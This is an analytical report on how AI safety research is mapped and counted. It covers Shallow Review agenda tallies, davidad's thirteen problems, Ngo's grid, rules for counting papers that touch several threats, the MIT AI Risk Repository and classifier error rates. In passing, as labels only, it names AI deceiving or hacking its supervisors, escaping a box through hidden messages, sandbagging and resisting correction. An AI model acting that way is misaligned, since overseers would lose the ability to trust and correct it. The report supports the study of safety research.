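| Black-box safety | study and adjust a model's behaviour from outside | 25 | 222 | 29% |
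| Interpretability | study what happens inside a model | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | test what a model can do or tends to do | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | develop concepts and mathematics for advanced AI | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Multi-agent work | align groups of AIs, or AI with society | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| AI-assisted alignment | use AI to supervise or explain other AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | design systems that are safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |
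| Total | | 74 | 772 | 100% |

An output can be a paper, a blog post or a piece of software, and the same output can be counted more than once. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* includes an OpenAI paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task makes it misbehave generally. The review lists the paper under emergent misalignment, character training and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training), so it counts twice in the black-box total and once in the interpretability total.

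The largest agendas are red-teaming (57 outputs), sparse coding (44) and capability evaluations (34). Reverse engineering, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a model, has 33. Half of the 74 agendas have eight outputs or fewer.

The branch totals understate work on AI-assisted alignment and overstate work on interactions between AI systems. The AI-assisted branch looks small partly because the team put 12 similar outputs under a black-box agenda for using existing models to align later ones. Several of those 12 are about debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides and a judge decides, although debate has its own heading in the AI-assisted branch. In the multi-agent branch, only 24 of the 62 outputs belong to the two agendas on how AI systems behave towards each other. The other 38 are mostly about whose values AI should follow and how it should fit into human institutions.

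### Research on AIs that hide things

The headings for evaluations come closest to naming threats. Shallow Review's *Evals* (2025) has 6 outputs on whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and 3 on whether they can copy themselves to other computers. Another 45 deal with concealment or the abilities it requires:

- 13 on deception
- 11 on whether a model understands its situation, including whether it is being tested
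- 9 on sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming
- 7 on scheming
- 5 on steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text

Four agendas in other branches also deal with possible concealment by models: controlling untrusted models (22 outputs), monitoring a model's written reasoning (17), lie detectors (11), and extracting knowledge that a model's answers leave out (9). Together with the evaluations, they account for 104 outputs, or 13% of the total. At the machine learning conferences, scheming, control and monitoring together make up 4% of safety papers.

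The 13% is a rough estimate. Some works are counted twice, such as a study of deception by Gerard Boxo and colleagues that the team listed under both lie detectors and latent knowledge. Other relevant work is listed under headings that don't mention deception. According to Arb Research, people working on sparse coding also hope to identify deception eventually, and including their 44 outputs would raise the share to 19%.

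### The thirteen problems

To connect agendas with dangers, the reviewers used 13 "orthodox problems". Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) adapts them from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) by David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Dalrymple wrote the list to explain how his own research programme would solve each problem if it proved feasible. For each agenda, the reviewers made what *Methodology* calls their "best guess" about which problems it would affect if it succeeded.

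Several of the problems involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others involve a pivotal process, a course of action drastic enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Problem | What it means | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise | a goal learned in training leads to unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | people can't rely on their own judgement of what it does | 26 |
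| Value is fragile and hard to specify | small errors in describing what people want could be catastrophic | 24 |
| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | it finds flaws in the programs that monitor it | 13 |
| Instrumental convergence | very different goals all give an AI reasons to preserve itself and gather resources | 8 |
| A boxed AI might escape | it gets out through hidden messages or by tricking staff | 8 |
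| Corrigibility is unnatural | an AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Fair pivotal processes | ending the danger should not give a few people too much power | 4 |
| Humans can't join a values handshake | people are too weak to bargain with superintelligences over values | 3 |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | humans do terrible things too | 3 |
| Someone else deploys first | a competitor releases an unsafe superintelligence | 3 |
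| Pivotal processes need dangerous capabilities | preventing catastrophe may take an AI that could cause one | 1 |
| Pivotal processes need incomprehensible plans | people may be unable to check the plan | 0 |

The reviewers made 128 links, 79 of them to the top three problems. These problems are very broad. Almost any trained system could behave badly in a new situation, so many methods might help with misgeneralisation. The reviewers linked sparse coding to all three problems.

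### What a link measures

A link means that an agenda would be relevant to a problem if it worked, regardless of how much research people have done on it. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI, which includes davidad's programme, want AI to produce plans or software with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a safety specification. The reviewers linked this agenda to five problems, although it has only five outputs, and linked red-teaming, which has 57 outputs, to two.

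A link doesn't depend on progress either. In the comments on his list, davidad said he didn't expect existing methods of checking such guarantees to scale well. Sparse coding kept its three links even though its entry cites a report of negative results from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had tried the main technique on practical tasks and was giving this research lower priority.

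Counting outputs would separate some of the problems that tie in the table. Deployment by someone else, values handshakes and humanlike minds are each linked to three agendas, but those agendas have 11, 21 and 31 outputs respectively. However, this would create a new error, because a link applies to a whole agenda, so irrelevant outputs would count too. Unlearning accounts for 18 of the 31 outputs linked to humanlike minds, and a method for erasing a model's knowledge of virology has little to do with whether humanlike minds are safe.

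Researchers sometimes disagree with the reviewers' guesses. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, someone familiar with a small group working on the mathematics of agents rejected the review's link between the group and values handshakes. The commenter said the group mainly wanted to understand the problems better so that others could avoid, postpone or solve them.

The zero for incomprehensible plans is also doubtful. The website defines this problem as plans that "may be too complex for humans to verify directly". Research on extracting a model's hidden knowledge aims partly to supervise AI on tasks that are too difficult for humans to verify directly, which is nearly the same problem. davidad's own solution, which is also how guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to work, is for people to check a specification in a language they can understand while software checks that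 the plan satisfies it. The reviewers linked neither agenda to the problem, so the zero probably reflects how they applied the categories more than an absence of research.

AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that research is very hard to categorise by its effects, because great discoveries often turn out to matter in several fields. For example, training a chatbot on human feedback made it more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Alignment researchers also disagree about which threat models are likely, so they disagree about which effects are good.

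### A list built around one superintelligence

Shallow Review calls the list "noncanonical" and attributes it to one view of the field. In this view, a developer builds a superintelligence whose goals are slightly wrong, and the system resists correction, deceives its supervisors, hacks its monitoring software and escapes. Even if a careful developer avoids all this, a less careful one might not, and someone must eventually carry out a pivotal process to end the danger. Eight of the 13 problems, as davidad words them, mention superintelligence or pivotal processes.

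The reviewers therefore linked work on other scenarios to problems that fit it badly. Researchers in the two agendas on aligning multiple AIs think that capable agents may first emerge among many others, all acting strategically. The reviewers linked both agendas to misgeneralisation, fooling human supervisors and hacking software supervisors. None of these describes harm that comes from AIs interacting, for instance by colluding. The review has 24 outputs on such interactions, but a reader couldn't tell this from the 13 counts alone.

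Other research isn't linked to any listed problem. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* agenda (2025) includes a paper by Been Kim and colleagues that presents a strategy against gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, people hand more and more of society's work to AI and slowly lose influence, without any system having to seize power. Gradual disempowerment isn't on the list, and the reviewers didn't link the agenda to any of the 13 problems that are. This also leaves the agenda's paper on auditing models for hidden objectives without a link, although it clearly bears on whether an AI can fool its supervisors.

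The list only partly covers misuse. When a commenter raised it, davidad said that misuse of superintelligence belonged under the problem of someone else deploying it first. He also said that people would have to deal with misuse sooner than accidents, because catastrophic misuse requires less advanced technology. The list has no obvious place for the earlier misuse he expects, such as a terrorist using a merely competent AI to make a weapon.

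The low count for deployment by someone else has a further cause. The reviewers linked this problem to three agendas:

- defending training data against poisoning
- making it harder to remove the safeguards on open-weight models
- AE Studio's search for overlooked ideas, especially ones that improve alignment and capabilities together

These might make a competitor's system safer, or make safety easier to adopt, but they wouldn't stop the competitor from going first. davidad's solution is an almost worldwide limit on the computing power used for AI, enforced by monitoring. Arb Research left out policy and most work on restraining capabilities, so research on his solution wouldn't be included in the count.

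The list does better on concentration of power among people, which Shallow Review includes in its description of fair pivotal processes. At least three of the four agendas linked to that problem are in the multi-agent branch, where researchers study how AI could support civic deliberation and other human institutions.

Many of the other problems also matter in scenarios without a single superintelligence. If millions of AIs run companies and government offices, each could still have goals that misgeneralise, and a good lie detector would be useful for all of them. The counts are therefore better evidence of which technical obstacles researchers are trying to remove than of which catastrophe they expect.

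### How difficult do the agendas assume alignment will be?

The reviewers also tagged agendas by their approach and by how optimistic they are, using categories from Ngo. The rows of Ngo's original grid describe how researchers work. Engineers try to make systems perform well, behaviourist scientists study how systems behave, and cognitivist scientists study the thinking behind the behaviour. The columns run from improving a model's average performance, through an intermediate step, to preventing its worst behaviour. Ngo put one example in each cell.

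| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | making models bigger | training on human feedback | adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | studying how training works | supervising AI on hard tasks | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | finding concepts inside a model | working out a model's mechanisms | theory of agents |

Ngo defines research near the bottom-right corner as alignment research and research near the top left as capabilities research. He regards most machine learning as neither, because it only improves performance on narrow tasks. He values work towards the bottom right most. The worst misbehaviour may be very rare, and may happen mainly when a model expects nobody to notice, so good average performance is weak evidence of safety. He also thinks that behaviour alone can't reveal an AI's motives. He compares machine learning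 to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists studied rewards and responses but couldn't explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before.

Arb Research added a fourth approach to the grid, mathematics and philosophy, which supplies concepts for the other three. It also changed the columns to show each agenda's "target case", meaning how difficult alignment would be in the situation the agenda is meant to help with. In the easy case, models find deception difficult and their written reasoning is faithful. In the worst case, power-seeking is common, and models can deceive people without practice and pass hidden messages. Arb Research labels the easy case "average" in its tags but "optimistic" in its definitions.

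| Target case | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25 | 327 | 42% |
| Pessimistic | 19 | 166 | 22% |
| Worst | 18 | 175 | 23% |
| None given | 12 | 104 | 13% |

The average case has the most outputs, mainly because of evaluations. Red-teaming, capability evaluations, autonomy evaluations and miscellaneous tests account for 124 outputs, and sparse coding adds another 44. The worst case includes control, reverse engineering and six of the nine theory agendas. Five of the six multi-agent agendas have no target case, perhaps because the reviewers' definitions mostly describe individual models.

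Ngo and Arb Research put similar research in different places in their versions of the grid. Ngo put adversarial robustness in the worst case, while Arb Research put the related work of red-teaming in the average case. Ngo put the study of a model's mechanisms in the pessimistic case, while Arb Research put reverse engineering in the worst case. Ngo admits that such placements are subjective. The commenter who rejected the link to values handshakes also said that the group's target case was "definitely not worst-case". The team replied that they had made the changes, but in 2025 they put agent foundations, the agenda that now lists the group's members, in the worst case.

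The difference affects how the field looks under Ngo's definition. Arb Research tagged at least ten agendas, with 67 outputs in total, as engineering for the average case, including data filtering, model specifications and safeguards against jailbreaks. Going by those tags, all of these agendas would be in the corner of Ngo's grid that he calls capabilities research. But people build safeguards to stop rare and determined attacks, so Ngo would probably put at least that agenda much further to the right.

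## How is a paper counted when it bears on several threat models?

A mapping that sorted papers by threat would still need a rule for papers that bear on several threats. For example, a method for reading a model's internal activity might reveal that the model is planning to escape, helping a user make a weapon, or secretly cooperating with another AI. The mapping could list a paper on this method under one of these threats, list it under all three, or divide it among them. This choice alone can determine which threat seems to get the most research.

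### Three counting rules

Call a paper *p* and a threat *t*, and let *n*(*p*) be the number of threats that the paper bears on.

- Single label: the count for *t* is the number of papers whose main threat is *t*.
- Whole counting: the count for *t* is the number of papers that bear on *t* at all.
- Fractional counting: the count for *t* is the sum of 1/*n*(*p*) over all the papers that bear on *t*.

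Suppose there are ten papers and three threats: AI takeover, misuse, and multi-agent failure. Four interpretability papers bear on all three threats, and their main label is takeover. Three other papers bear only on misuse, and the last three bear only on multi-agent failure.

| Rule | Takeover | Misuse | Multi-agent failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Whole counting | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18 |
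| Fractional counting | 1.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 10 |

Takeover ranks first under the single-label rule and last under the other two, although the papers are the same. The four interpretability papers bear on every threat, so they add four points to each threat under whole counting and one and a third under fractional counting. Since every threat gains the same amount, the ranking under these two rules depends only on the specialised papers, none of which address takeover.

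If the four papers are mostly about takeover, they could be split unequally, with most of each paper counting towards it. If takeover receives a share *w* of each of the four and the other two threats split the rest equally, takeover's count is 4*w* and each of the others has 3 + 2(1 − *w*). Fractional counting sets *w* at one third, and the single-label rule sets it at 1. Takeover comes first only if *w* is more than five-sixths. At two-thirds, it would still be last, with 2.67 points against 3.67 for each of the others.

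A threat's fractional count also depends on how finely the mapping divides the other threats. Suppose the mapping splits misuse into biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the four interpretability papers bear on both. Each of those papers now bears on four threats, so takeover falls from 1.33 points to 1, while the two kinds of misuse add up to 5 points instead of 4.33. A mapping can therefore make misuse look better studied by describing it in more detail. Whole counting leaves takeover at 4, but adding the two kinds of misuse together gives 11 from only seven papers.

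### What the rules measure

Bibliometric researchers have long had this problem with co-authored papers. *Validation of counting methods in bibliometrics* (2020) describes the usual choice as giving each author one credit or sharing one credit among them, but notes that the literature contains many other methods. Most bibliometric analyses use whole counting, which bibliometricians call full counting. Its critics complain that the totals add up to more papers than exist, as happens when every country gets a point for each paper it contributed to.

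*The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012) prefers fractional counting for comparing universities, mainly because full counting includes a joint paper once for every organisation involved. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) also favours fractional counting for many purposes, but acknowledges that researchers may find it unintuitive. For example, if a researcher's best paper has five authors, fractional counting gives it less weight than a minor paper the researcher wrote alone.

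*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) points out that the two rules may measure different things. Full counting measures participation, such as the number of papers a country contributed to.

The comparison between threats and co-authors is imperfect. If three universities write a paper together, each has probably done only part of the work, but a good lie detector is no less useful against a scheming model because it also works on a model that is colluding with others. Whole counting is therefore better for someone who wants to know how many papers might help with a threat. The results should be given as percentages of papers, which in the example are 40% for takeover and 70% for each of the other two threats. These add up to 180%, so they can't be shown in a pie chart.

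Fractional counting helps show how researchers divide their effort, because the fractions add up to the total number of papers. But it assumes that researchers cared equally about every threat their paper bears on. If the four interpretability teams were worried only about takeover, the single-label count describes their effort better.

### Which rules the mappings use

The study of three machine learning conferences gives each paper a single label, so the counts for its 17 subdomains add up to its 2,328 safety papers. It labels 34 papers as scheming and deception, so at least that many bear on the subject. If one in ten of the 657 interpretability papers could also help to catch a scheming model, counting each paper under every subject it bears on would put about 100 under scheming and deception.

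ETO uses whole counting, giving a full point to every author country and every author organisation. For academic subjects such as biology and chemistry, it usually counts an article towards the three subjects that its models score highest. ETO calls this a liberal standard that tends to raise the totals. A paper purely about chemistry will therefore also count towards two other subjects, while one that spans five will count towards only three. AI and its subfields have separate models, so an article can count as both AI safety research and research on language models, or as neither.

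Two projects divided papers among organisations, but neither divided them among threat models. The 2020 database of research on transformative AI used fractional counting, giving each organisation behind a paper an equal share. Its compilers expected that some organisations had contributed more than others, but couldn't measure this with a reasonable amount of work. The study of generative AI papers from companies and universities came closer to measuring contributions by using each institution's share of a paper's authors.

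The Shallow Review's repeated entries come close to whole counting. But different team members wrote the entries for different agendas, and they probably didn't check every output against all 74 agendas. An output may be missing from an agenda where it belongs because the person writing that entry didn't think of it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used whole counting, but allowed at most three labels per paper. They labelled their safety and ethics papers twice, first with only the categories from the paper's own field and then with both fields' categories. In the combined scheme, even for safety papers that barely engage with ethics, 28% of their categories came from the ethics list. A mapping with only safety categories will therefore miss some of what safety papers are about, whichever counting rule it uses.

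### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the fullest attempt to classify material by several risks at once, but it doesn't cover safety research in general. It includes only documents that propose a classification of AI risks, so a paper presenting a new interpretability technique would not qualify. A team led by Peter Slattery screened 7,945 records from its searches and found 43 suitable documents, then added 31 that experts had recommended. The team excluded documents about a single kind of risk or a single industry.

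The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 documents. Its *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4 on 4 December 2025. Version 4 added nine documents and about 200 risks, and is still the latest version listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project. The journal *Patterns* published the team's paper in March 2026, by which time the repository had 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

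The team extracted each risk as its authors had described it and classified it in two ways. The causal taxonomy has three parts:

- the entity that causes the risk (a human, an AI, or other)
- the intent (intentional, unintentional, or other)
- the timing (before deployment, after it, or other)

"Other" includes risks that arise from people and AI interacting and risks that are unclearly described. The documents attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and 62% of risks arise after deployment.

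The most common combination, at 18% of risks, is a human deliberately causing harm with a deployed system, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to design a weapon. Deployed AI systems causing harm intentionally, the combination closest to a takeover, make up 5%. Deployed AI systems causing harm unintentionally make up 14%, but this includes harms as different as a biased hiring program and a market crash caused by trading agents.

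The domain taxonomy sorts harms and hazards into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Together, the two taxonomies record who causes a harm, whether they mean to, when it happens and what kind of harm it is. This covers most of a threat model but leaves out the steps between the cause and the catastrophe.

The seven subdomains below are among those closest to catastrophe scenarios.

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
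|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | 7% | 49% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 4% | 41% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 34% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% |

The first column is a single-label count. The Domain Taxonomy allows for risks that span several domains, but *The AI risk repository* explains that in practice the coders put each risk in the "single most relevant category". The second column is a whole count, because a document counts towards every subdomain in which it has at least one risk. The subdomain for AIs pursuing their own goals ranks above the one for cyberattacks and weapons in the first column and below it in the second. More documents mention weapons, but those that discuss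 misaligned goals tend to list more separate risks under that heading.

Multi-agent risks differ even more between the columns. They make up the same share of risks as loss of human agency but appear in only five documents, which average about nine multi-agent risks each. One of the five covers nothing else. Most classifications of AI risks leave multi-agent risks out entirely, though someone using the first column might think they are a moderately common concern.

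The repository's categories can also bear on several threat models, as research papers do. The dangerous capabilities subdomain covers abilities such as hacking and deception, which could cause mass harm if a criminal or a misaligned AI used them, or if a system malfunctioned. If a document warns that models are getting better at hacking without mentioning who might exploit this, the coders can record the capability but can't tell which threat model the writer had in mind.

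The team placed about 87% of the risks in a subdomain. The rest were too vague or weren't really risks. One person coded each risk and discussed it with colleagues where relevant, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, so a category with many entries could be less dangerous than one with few.

### Who should decide which threats a paper addresses?

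All three counting rules require someone to decide which threats a paper bears on. That decision could be based on the paper's stated aim, a reader's judgement, or how people eventually use the research. These could give three different answers for the imagined paper about detecting a model's false statements. Its stated aim is to catch scheming models. A reader might add multi-agent failure, since the tool could reveal when one AI is lying to another. Ten years later, people might mainly use the tool to stop hospital chatbots from giving patients wrong information, which has little to do with any catastrophe.

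A paper's stated aim is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can look it up in the paper. Using it also keeps the mappers' own views about AI risk out of the count. The MIT team took a similar approach, coding risks as the documents presented them and trying not to infer what the writers meant.

But authors often don't name a threat, as in more than a third of the safety papers Silva examined. Others may name one because it is fashionable or a funder cares about it.

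Authors can also discuss a threat without doing much about it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh separately examined the small minority of papers that bring safety and ethics together or engage seriously with both. Depending on which of these the papers did, 42% to 50% dealt with discrimination and related harms, but only 18% to 25% offered methods for making systems fairer. Some of the others may have proposed different remedies, but counting every paper that dealt with discrimination would exaggerate how many people are working on fairness methods.

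A few papers argue that a risk is exaggerated. In the same group of papers, a language model recorded the position a paper took each time the paper discussed a risk or remedy. Papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and disputed it in about 1%. Disputes are too rare here to distort a total much, but whoever builds a mapping still has to decide whether a paper arguing that AI takeover is implausible counts as research on takeover.

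A reader can apply one standard to every paper and notice uses that the authors left out. The Shallow Review's problem tags are judgements of this kind. Language models now make such judgements practical for thousands of papers. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), GPT-4o assigned each harm reported in the news to one of the MIT repository's seven domains. On 300 harms that people had already labelled, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90.

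That was an easier task than labelling research papers by threat. A news story about AI harm usually makes the harm clear, while an abstract about a new training method may not mention one. A model can also perform well on average but misinterpret a single category badly enough to spoil a finding. The MIT group and CSET used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by risk, and "governance failure" was among the most covered risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns against relying on this result because the model didn't interpret the category well enough.

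Readers also disagree when a judgement is subtle. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and how far it integrates the two fields' concerns, then scored 272 papers themselves. Cohen's kappa between their scores and the model's was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The final scores may well be better, but the higher figures no longer measure agreement between independent readers. Deciding whether a paper bears on takeover could be just as difficult, especially since readers would bring their own opinions about how a takeover might happen.

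With enough imagination, a reader can connect interpretability to almost any threat. A mapping could limit this by requiring a specific reason for each link, such as a test in the paper that resembles the threat, and by excluding links that depend on several further inventions. It would then omit some early theoretical work, which often needs several further inventions before it can be used.

Eventual use is the most relevant standard in principle, since the point of safety research is to prevent harm, but nobody can apply it to new papers, which are the ones donors and researchers most need to know about. Under this standard, a fashionable introduction wouldn't affect how a paper is counted, and researchers would get credit for solving a problem they weren't thinking about. However, the figures for 2026 would keep changing for decades as people found new uses for old methods. Companies may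 also keep their use of a technique secret, and it is hard to show that a safeguard prevented a catastrophe. The standard also favours defences against common dangers. A safeguard against misuse might block attacks every day, while a good method for stopping a takeover might never face a real attempt.

A mapping of current research would do best to record the threats the authors state and those a reader judges relevant in separate columns, along with the main threat and a short reason for each link. Anyone could then apply all three counting rules to either column and see whether a threat's rank changes. As a later check, the makers of a mapping could find out where people had used the results of a sample of ten-year-old papers, and whether the authors or the readers had predicted that use better.

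## How complete and accurate are the mappings?

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) turned Riedel and Deibel's database into a test for text classifiers. In an accompanying questionnaire about the data, Riedel wrote that there were "undoubtedly tons of papers we failed to find" and that the pair had undoubtedly made mistakes in applying their own criteria. Most mappings probably deserve a similar warning. Few of their makers have measured how much they missed or mislabelled, and much of the evidence therefore comes from errors that somebody happened to notice.

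### Work that never enters the count

Nobody outside the AI companies can count their unpublished research, so Arb Research say their review is off by "some additional unknown factor". The review's profile of OpenAI names six safety teams and committees but no public alignment agenda, only one researcher's personal views. As with MIRI, publishing less doesn't necessarily mean a company is doing less research.

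Citation searches tend to miss blog posts. Corm, the former trader who had Claude build a database, found only a couple of forum posts in the first search and couldn't think of a systematic way to find more. The reader who noticed that *Distill* was missing also asked about Transformer Circuits, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. The database had arXiv copies of all but two of the site's articles.

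Some of those arXiv copies have almost no citations, presumably because people cite the web versions, so the reader hadn't known about them. Ranking the database by arXiv citations would therefore put some influential articles near the bottom. The website also has monthly updates and extra results that never become papers. Corm has since started adding forum posts from an existing public dataset, but its maintainer warned that the software doesn't collect comments yet. Some of the best criticism is in comments, including Steinhardt's objections to the database of research on transformative AI (TAI).

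Chinese research is another gap. ETO covers it poorly, and Arb Research describe seven Chinese companies but mostly discuss how capable their models are. They mention that academic safety research in China is growing but don't give it its own section. A Chinese-language paper about loss of control could easily be missing from every mapping described so far, even though the same researchers' English conference papers would appear in several.

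Conference counts also leave out rejected papers. The three big machine learning conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions. If safety papers had about the same acceptance rate, the 999 accepted in 2026 came from roughly 3,300 to 5,000 submissions, and reviewers rejected roughly 2,300 to 4,000. The number of distinct rejected papers is smaller because researchers resubmit. Many rejected papers are also available as preprints.

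Rejections distort a comparison between topics only if reviewers are stricter with some topics than with others. For example, if reviewers accepted 30% of interpretability papers and 15% of papers on scheming, equal numbers of submissions would produce twice as many published papers on interpretability, and a reader would wrongly conclude that twice as many people had worked on interpretability.

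Arb Research admit that ideas nobody has written up properly are the hardest to find. Riedel and Deibel require a blog post to be well known already, which would exclude a little-read post even if it later started a line of research.

The overlap between two independently made lists would allow a rough estimate of how many papers both missed, much as ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose one mapping has 300 papers from a given year, another has 200, and 120 papers are on both. The first list contains 60% of the second, so perhaps it contains 60% of all the relevant papers from that year, which would make the total 500. Together the lists have 380 different papers, so about 120 would be missing from both.

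For safety research, the estimate would probably be too low. Mappings draw on many of the same sources, so a paper that is easy to find for one mapping is easy to find for the others too. Secret research would be missing from both lists, so it wouldn't affect the estimate.

### The missing papers of 2020

When Riedel and Deibel released their database in December 2020, they were surprised to find that safety organisations had produced almost a third fewer technical papers that year than in 2019.

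| Technical safety work | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| Web items, such as blog posts | 125 | 161 |

The fall affected many organisations, including the four largest producers of technical papers, so a decline at one organisation can't explain it. Papers from outside the safety organisations (the second row minus the first) rose from 19 to 32.

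One possible explanation is that Riedel and Deibel's sources did not yet include some recent papers. They relied on organisations' lists and existing reviews, but researchers take a while to tell their employers about new papers, and a review can't include anything published after it. They thought this effect might be large. But it should also have lowered their count of recent papers on governance and strategy, and that count didn't fall.

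The pandemic may also explain the missing papers, since most were conference papers and 2020 was a bad year for conferences. However, the number of conference papers on governance and strategy rose.

Researchers may also have moved to blog posts, to other organisations, or to governance and strategy. MIRI had already stopped publishing most of its work. Apart from blog posts, its only 2020 items in the database were old preprints newly published in journals or proceedings.

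Those old preprints make the drop harder to explain. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance, then changed the date when a journal or conference published it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory, had been available since at least 2017, but they counted it towards 2020. This practice moves papers from earlier years to the latest one, so 2020 should have looked unusually productive.

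Riedel and Deibel listed these possibilities without choosing one. They warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from any of their data, and decided not to compare organisations' output over time. Late discovery probably explains a good part of the drop, since the year hadn't ended, but it doesn't explain why only technical work fell. The rise in outside papers is consistent with a real shift between organisations, but Riedel and Deibel's search for those papers was too patchy to prove it.

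A second search for 2020 papers a few years later, using the same rules, could have largely settled why papers were missing. If it had found most of them, late discovery would be the explanation. The database stops at 2020, so it can't provide that comparison. ETO has a similar problem with its two most recent years, so apparent changes at the end of a trend line are usually the least reliable.

### How small errors distort a small field

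Suppose 200 of the 10,000 papers in a corpus (2%) are about safety. A classifier with 80% recall finds 160 of them. It also wrongly selects 1% of the other 9,800 papers, which adds 98. Researchers using it would report 258 safety papers, or 2.58% of the corpus, but only 62% of those would be about safety. A 1% error rate adds this many papers because the other papers outnumber the safety papers 49 to 1.

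They can correct the total if they know the classifier's error rates. Let *p* be the true share of safety papers, *m* the measured share, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of other papers that the classifier wrongly selects. The measured share has a correct part and a mistaken part:

*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

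In the example, this is (2.58% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 2%. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't identify which 98 papers were wrongly included.

It is hard to measure *f* accurately enough. Suppose people hand-label 1,000 papers that aren't about safety and find that the classifier wrongly selected 10. They would estimate *f* at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With the same measured share, the true share could then be anywhere from about 1% to 2.6%, which leaves the size of the field uncertain by more than a factor of two.

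Researchers who know the precision in the corpus itself can correct the count more quickly by multiplying the number of selected papers by precision and dividing by recall. With ETO's validation figures of 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall, its count of 56,000 safety articles would fall to about 51,000, because the wrongly included and missed articles nearly cancel out. But if precision in the full corpus were only 50% and recall were the same, the corrected count would be about 35,000.

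False positives also hide growth. If the true share doubled from 1% to 2%, the imaginary classifier would report a rise from 1.79% to 2.58%, an increase of only 44%. But if words like "alignment" and "trustworthy" become more common in ordinary papers, *f* may rise, and safety research will seem to grow even if its true share stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing threats within the field. A mistake rate that hardly affects the count of 657 interpretability papers could make the count of 34 papers on scheming and deception almost meaningless. If the conference study's language model had wrongly put just 1% of the other 2,294 safety papers under scheming and deception, 23 of the 34 would be mistakes. The model could also have missed many papers that do belong there.

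### Can people and models recognise a safety paper?

RAFT has 11 classification tasks of the kind that researchers give to assistants. One of them is a direct test, in which the labeller must decide whether a paper belongs in the TAI database. Alex and colleagues, who included Riedel, supplied Riedel and Deibel's criteria and 50 labelled examples, and kept 1,639 other items for testing.

Crowd workers labelled 100 of the test items for comparison with the models. They first had to pass a qualifying round, and could look things up online. Five people labelled each item, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

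| Labeller | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, with examples | 0.656 |
| GPT-2, with examples | 0.612 |
| Crowd workers | 0.609 |
| AdaBoost, an older method based on word counts | 0.556 |
| GPT-3, with instructions only | 0.362 |
| Always choosing the more common label | 0.344 |

The score is the average F1 for the two labels. A perfect labeller would score 1 and a coin toss about 0.5, so the crowd workers did only slightly better than chance. Their result comes from just 100 items, which is too few to show that GPT-3 was better than they were. Voting removes careless mistakes, but it doesn't help if most of the voters misunderstand what makes research relevant to TAI. Alex and colleagues classed this as a task that needs expert knowledge but didn't test any experts.

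GPT-3's performance depended heavily on the examples it was given. In a trial on the 50 labelled items, its score rose from 0.48 to 0.70 when the researchers replaced random examples with those most similar to the new paper. With instructions and no examples, it did hardly better than a program that always gives the same answer.

Models soon improved. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced T-Few, which adapts a model to a task by training a small number of extra parameters. Using the 50 examples, T-Few scored 0.736 on the TAI task, well above the crowd workers. Adapting the model to a task took about half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2.

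These scores measure agreement with Riedel and Deibel, who could be wrong. One of the 50 public examples with the label "TAI safety research" is "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?", by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. Its abstract is about black holes, strange matter and vacuum decay, and doesn't mention AI. A labeller who followed the written criteria would probably reject it and lose a point. Several other examples have no abstract, so anyone who didn't look them up had to judge from little more than the title.

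The test also differs from a real search. About half of its items are safety papers, judging by the score for always choosing the more common label, so false positives are a much smaller problem than in a corpus where only 2% are. But many of the rejected papers came from AI safety reading lists, so they are harder to tell apart from the accepted ones than a random paper on tumour detection would be.

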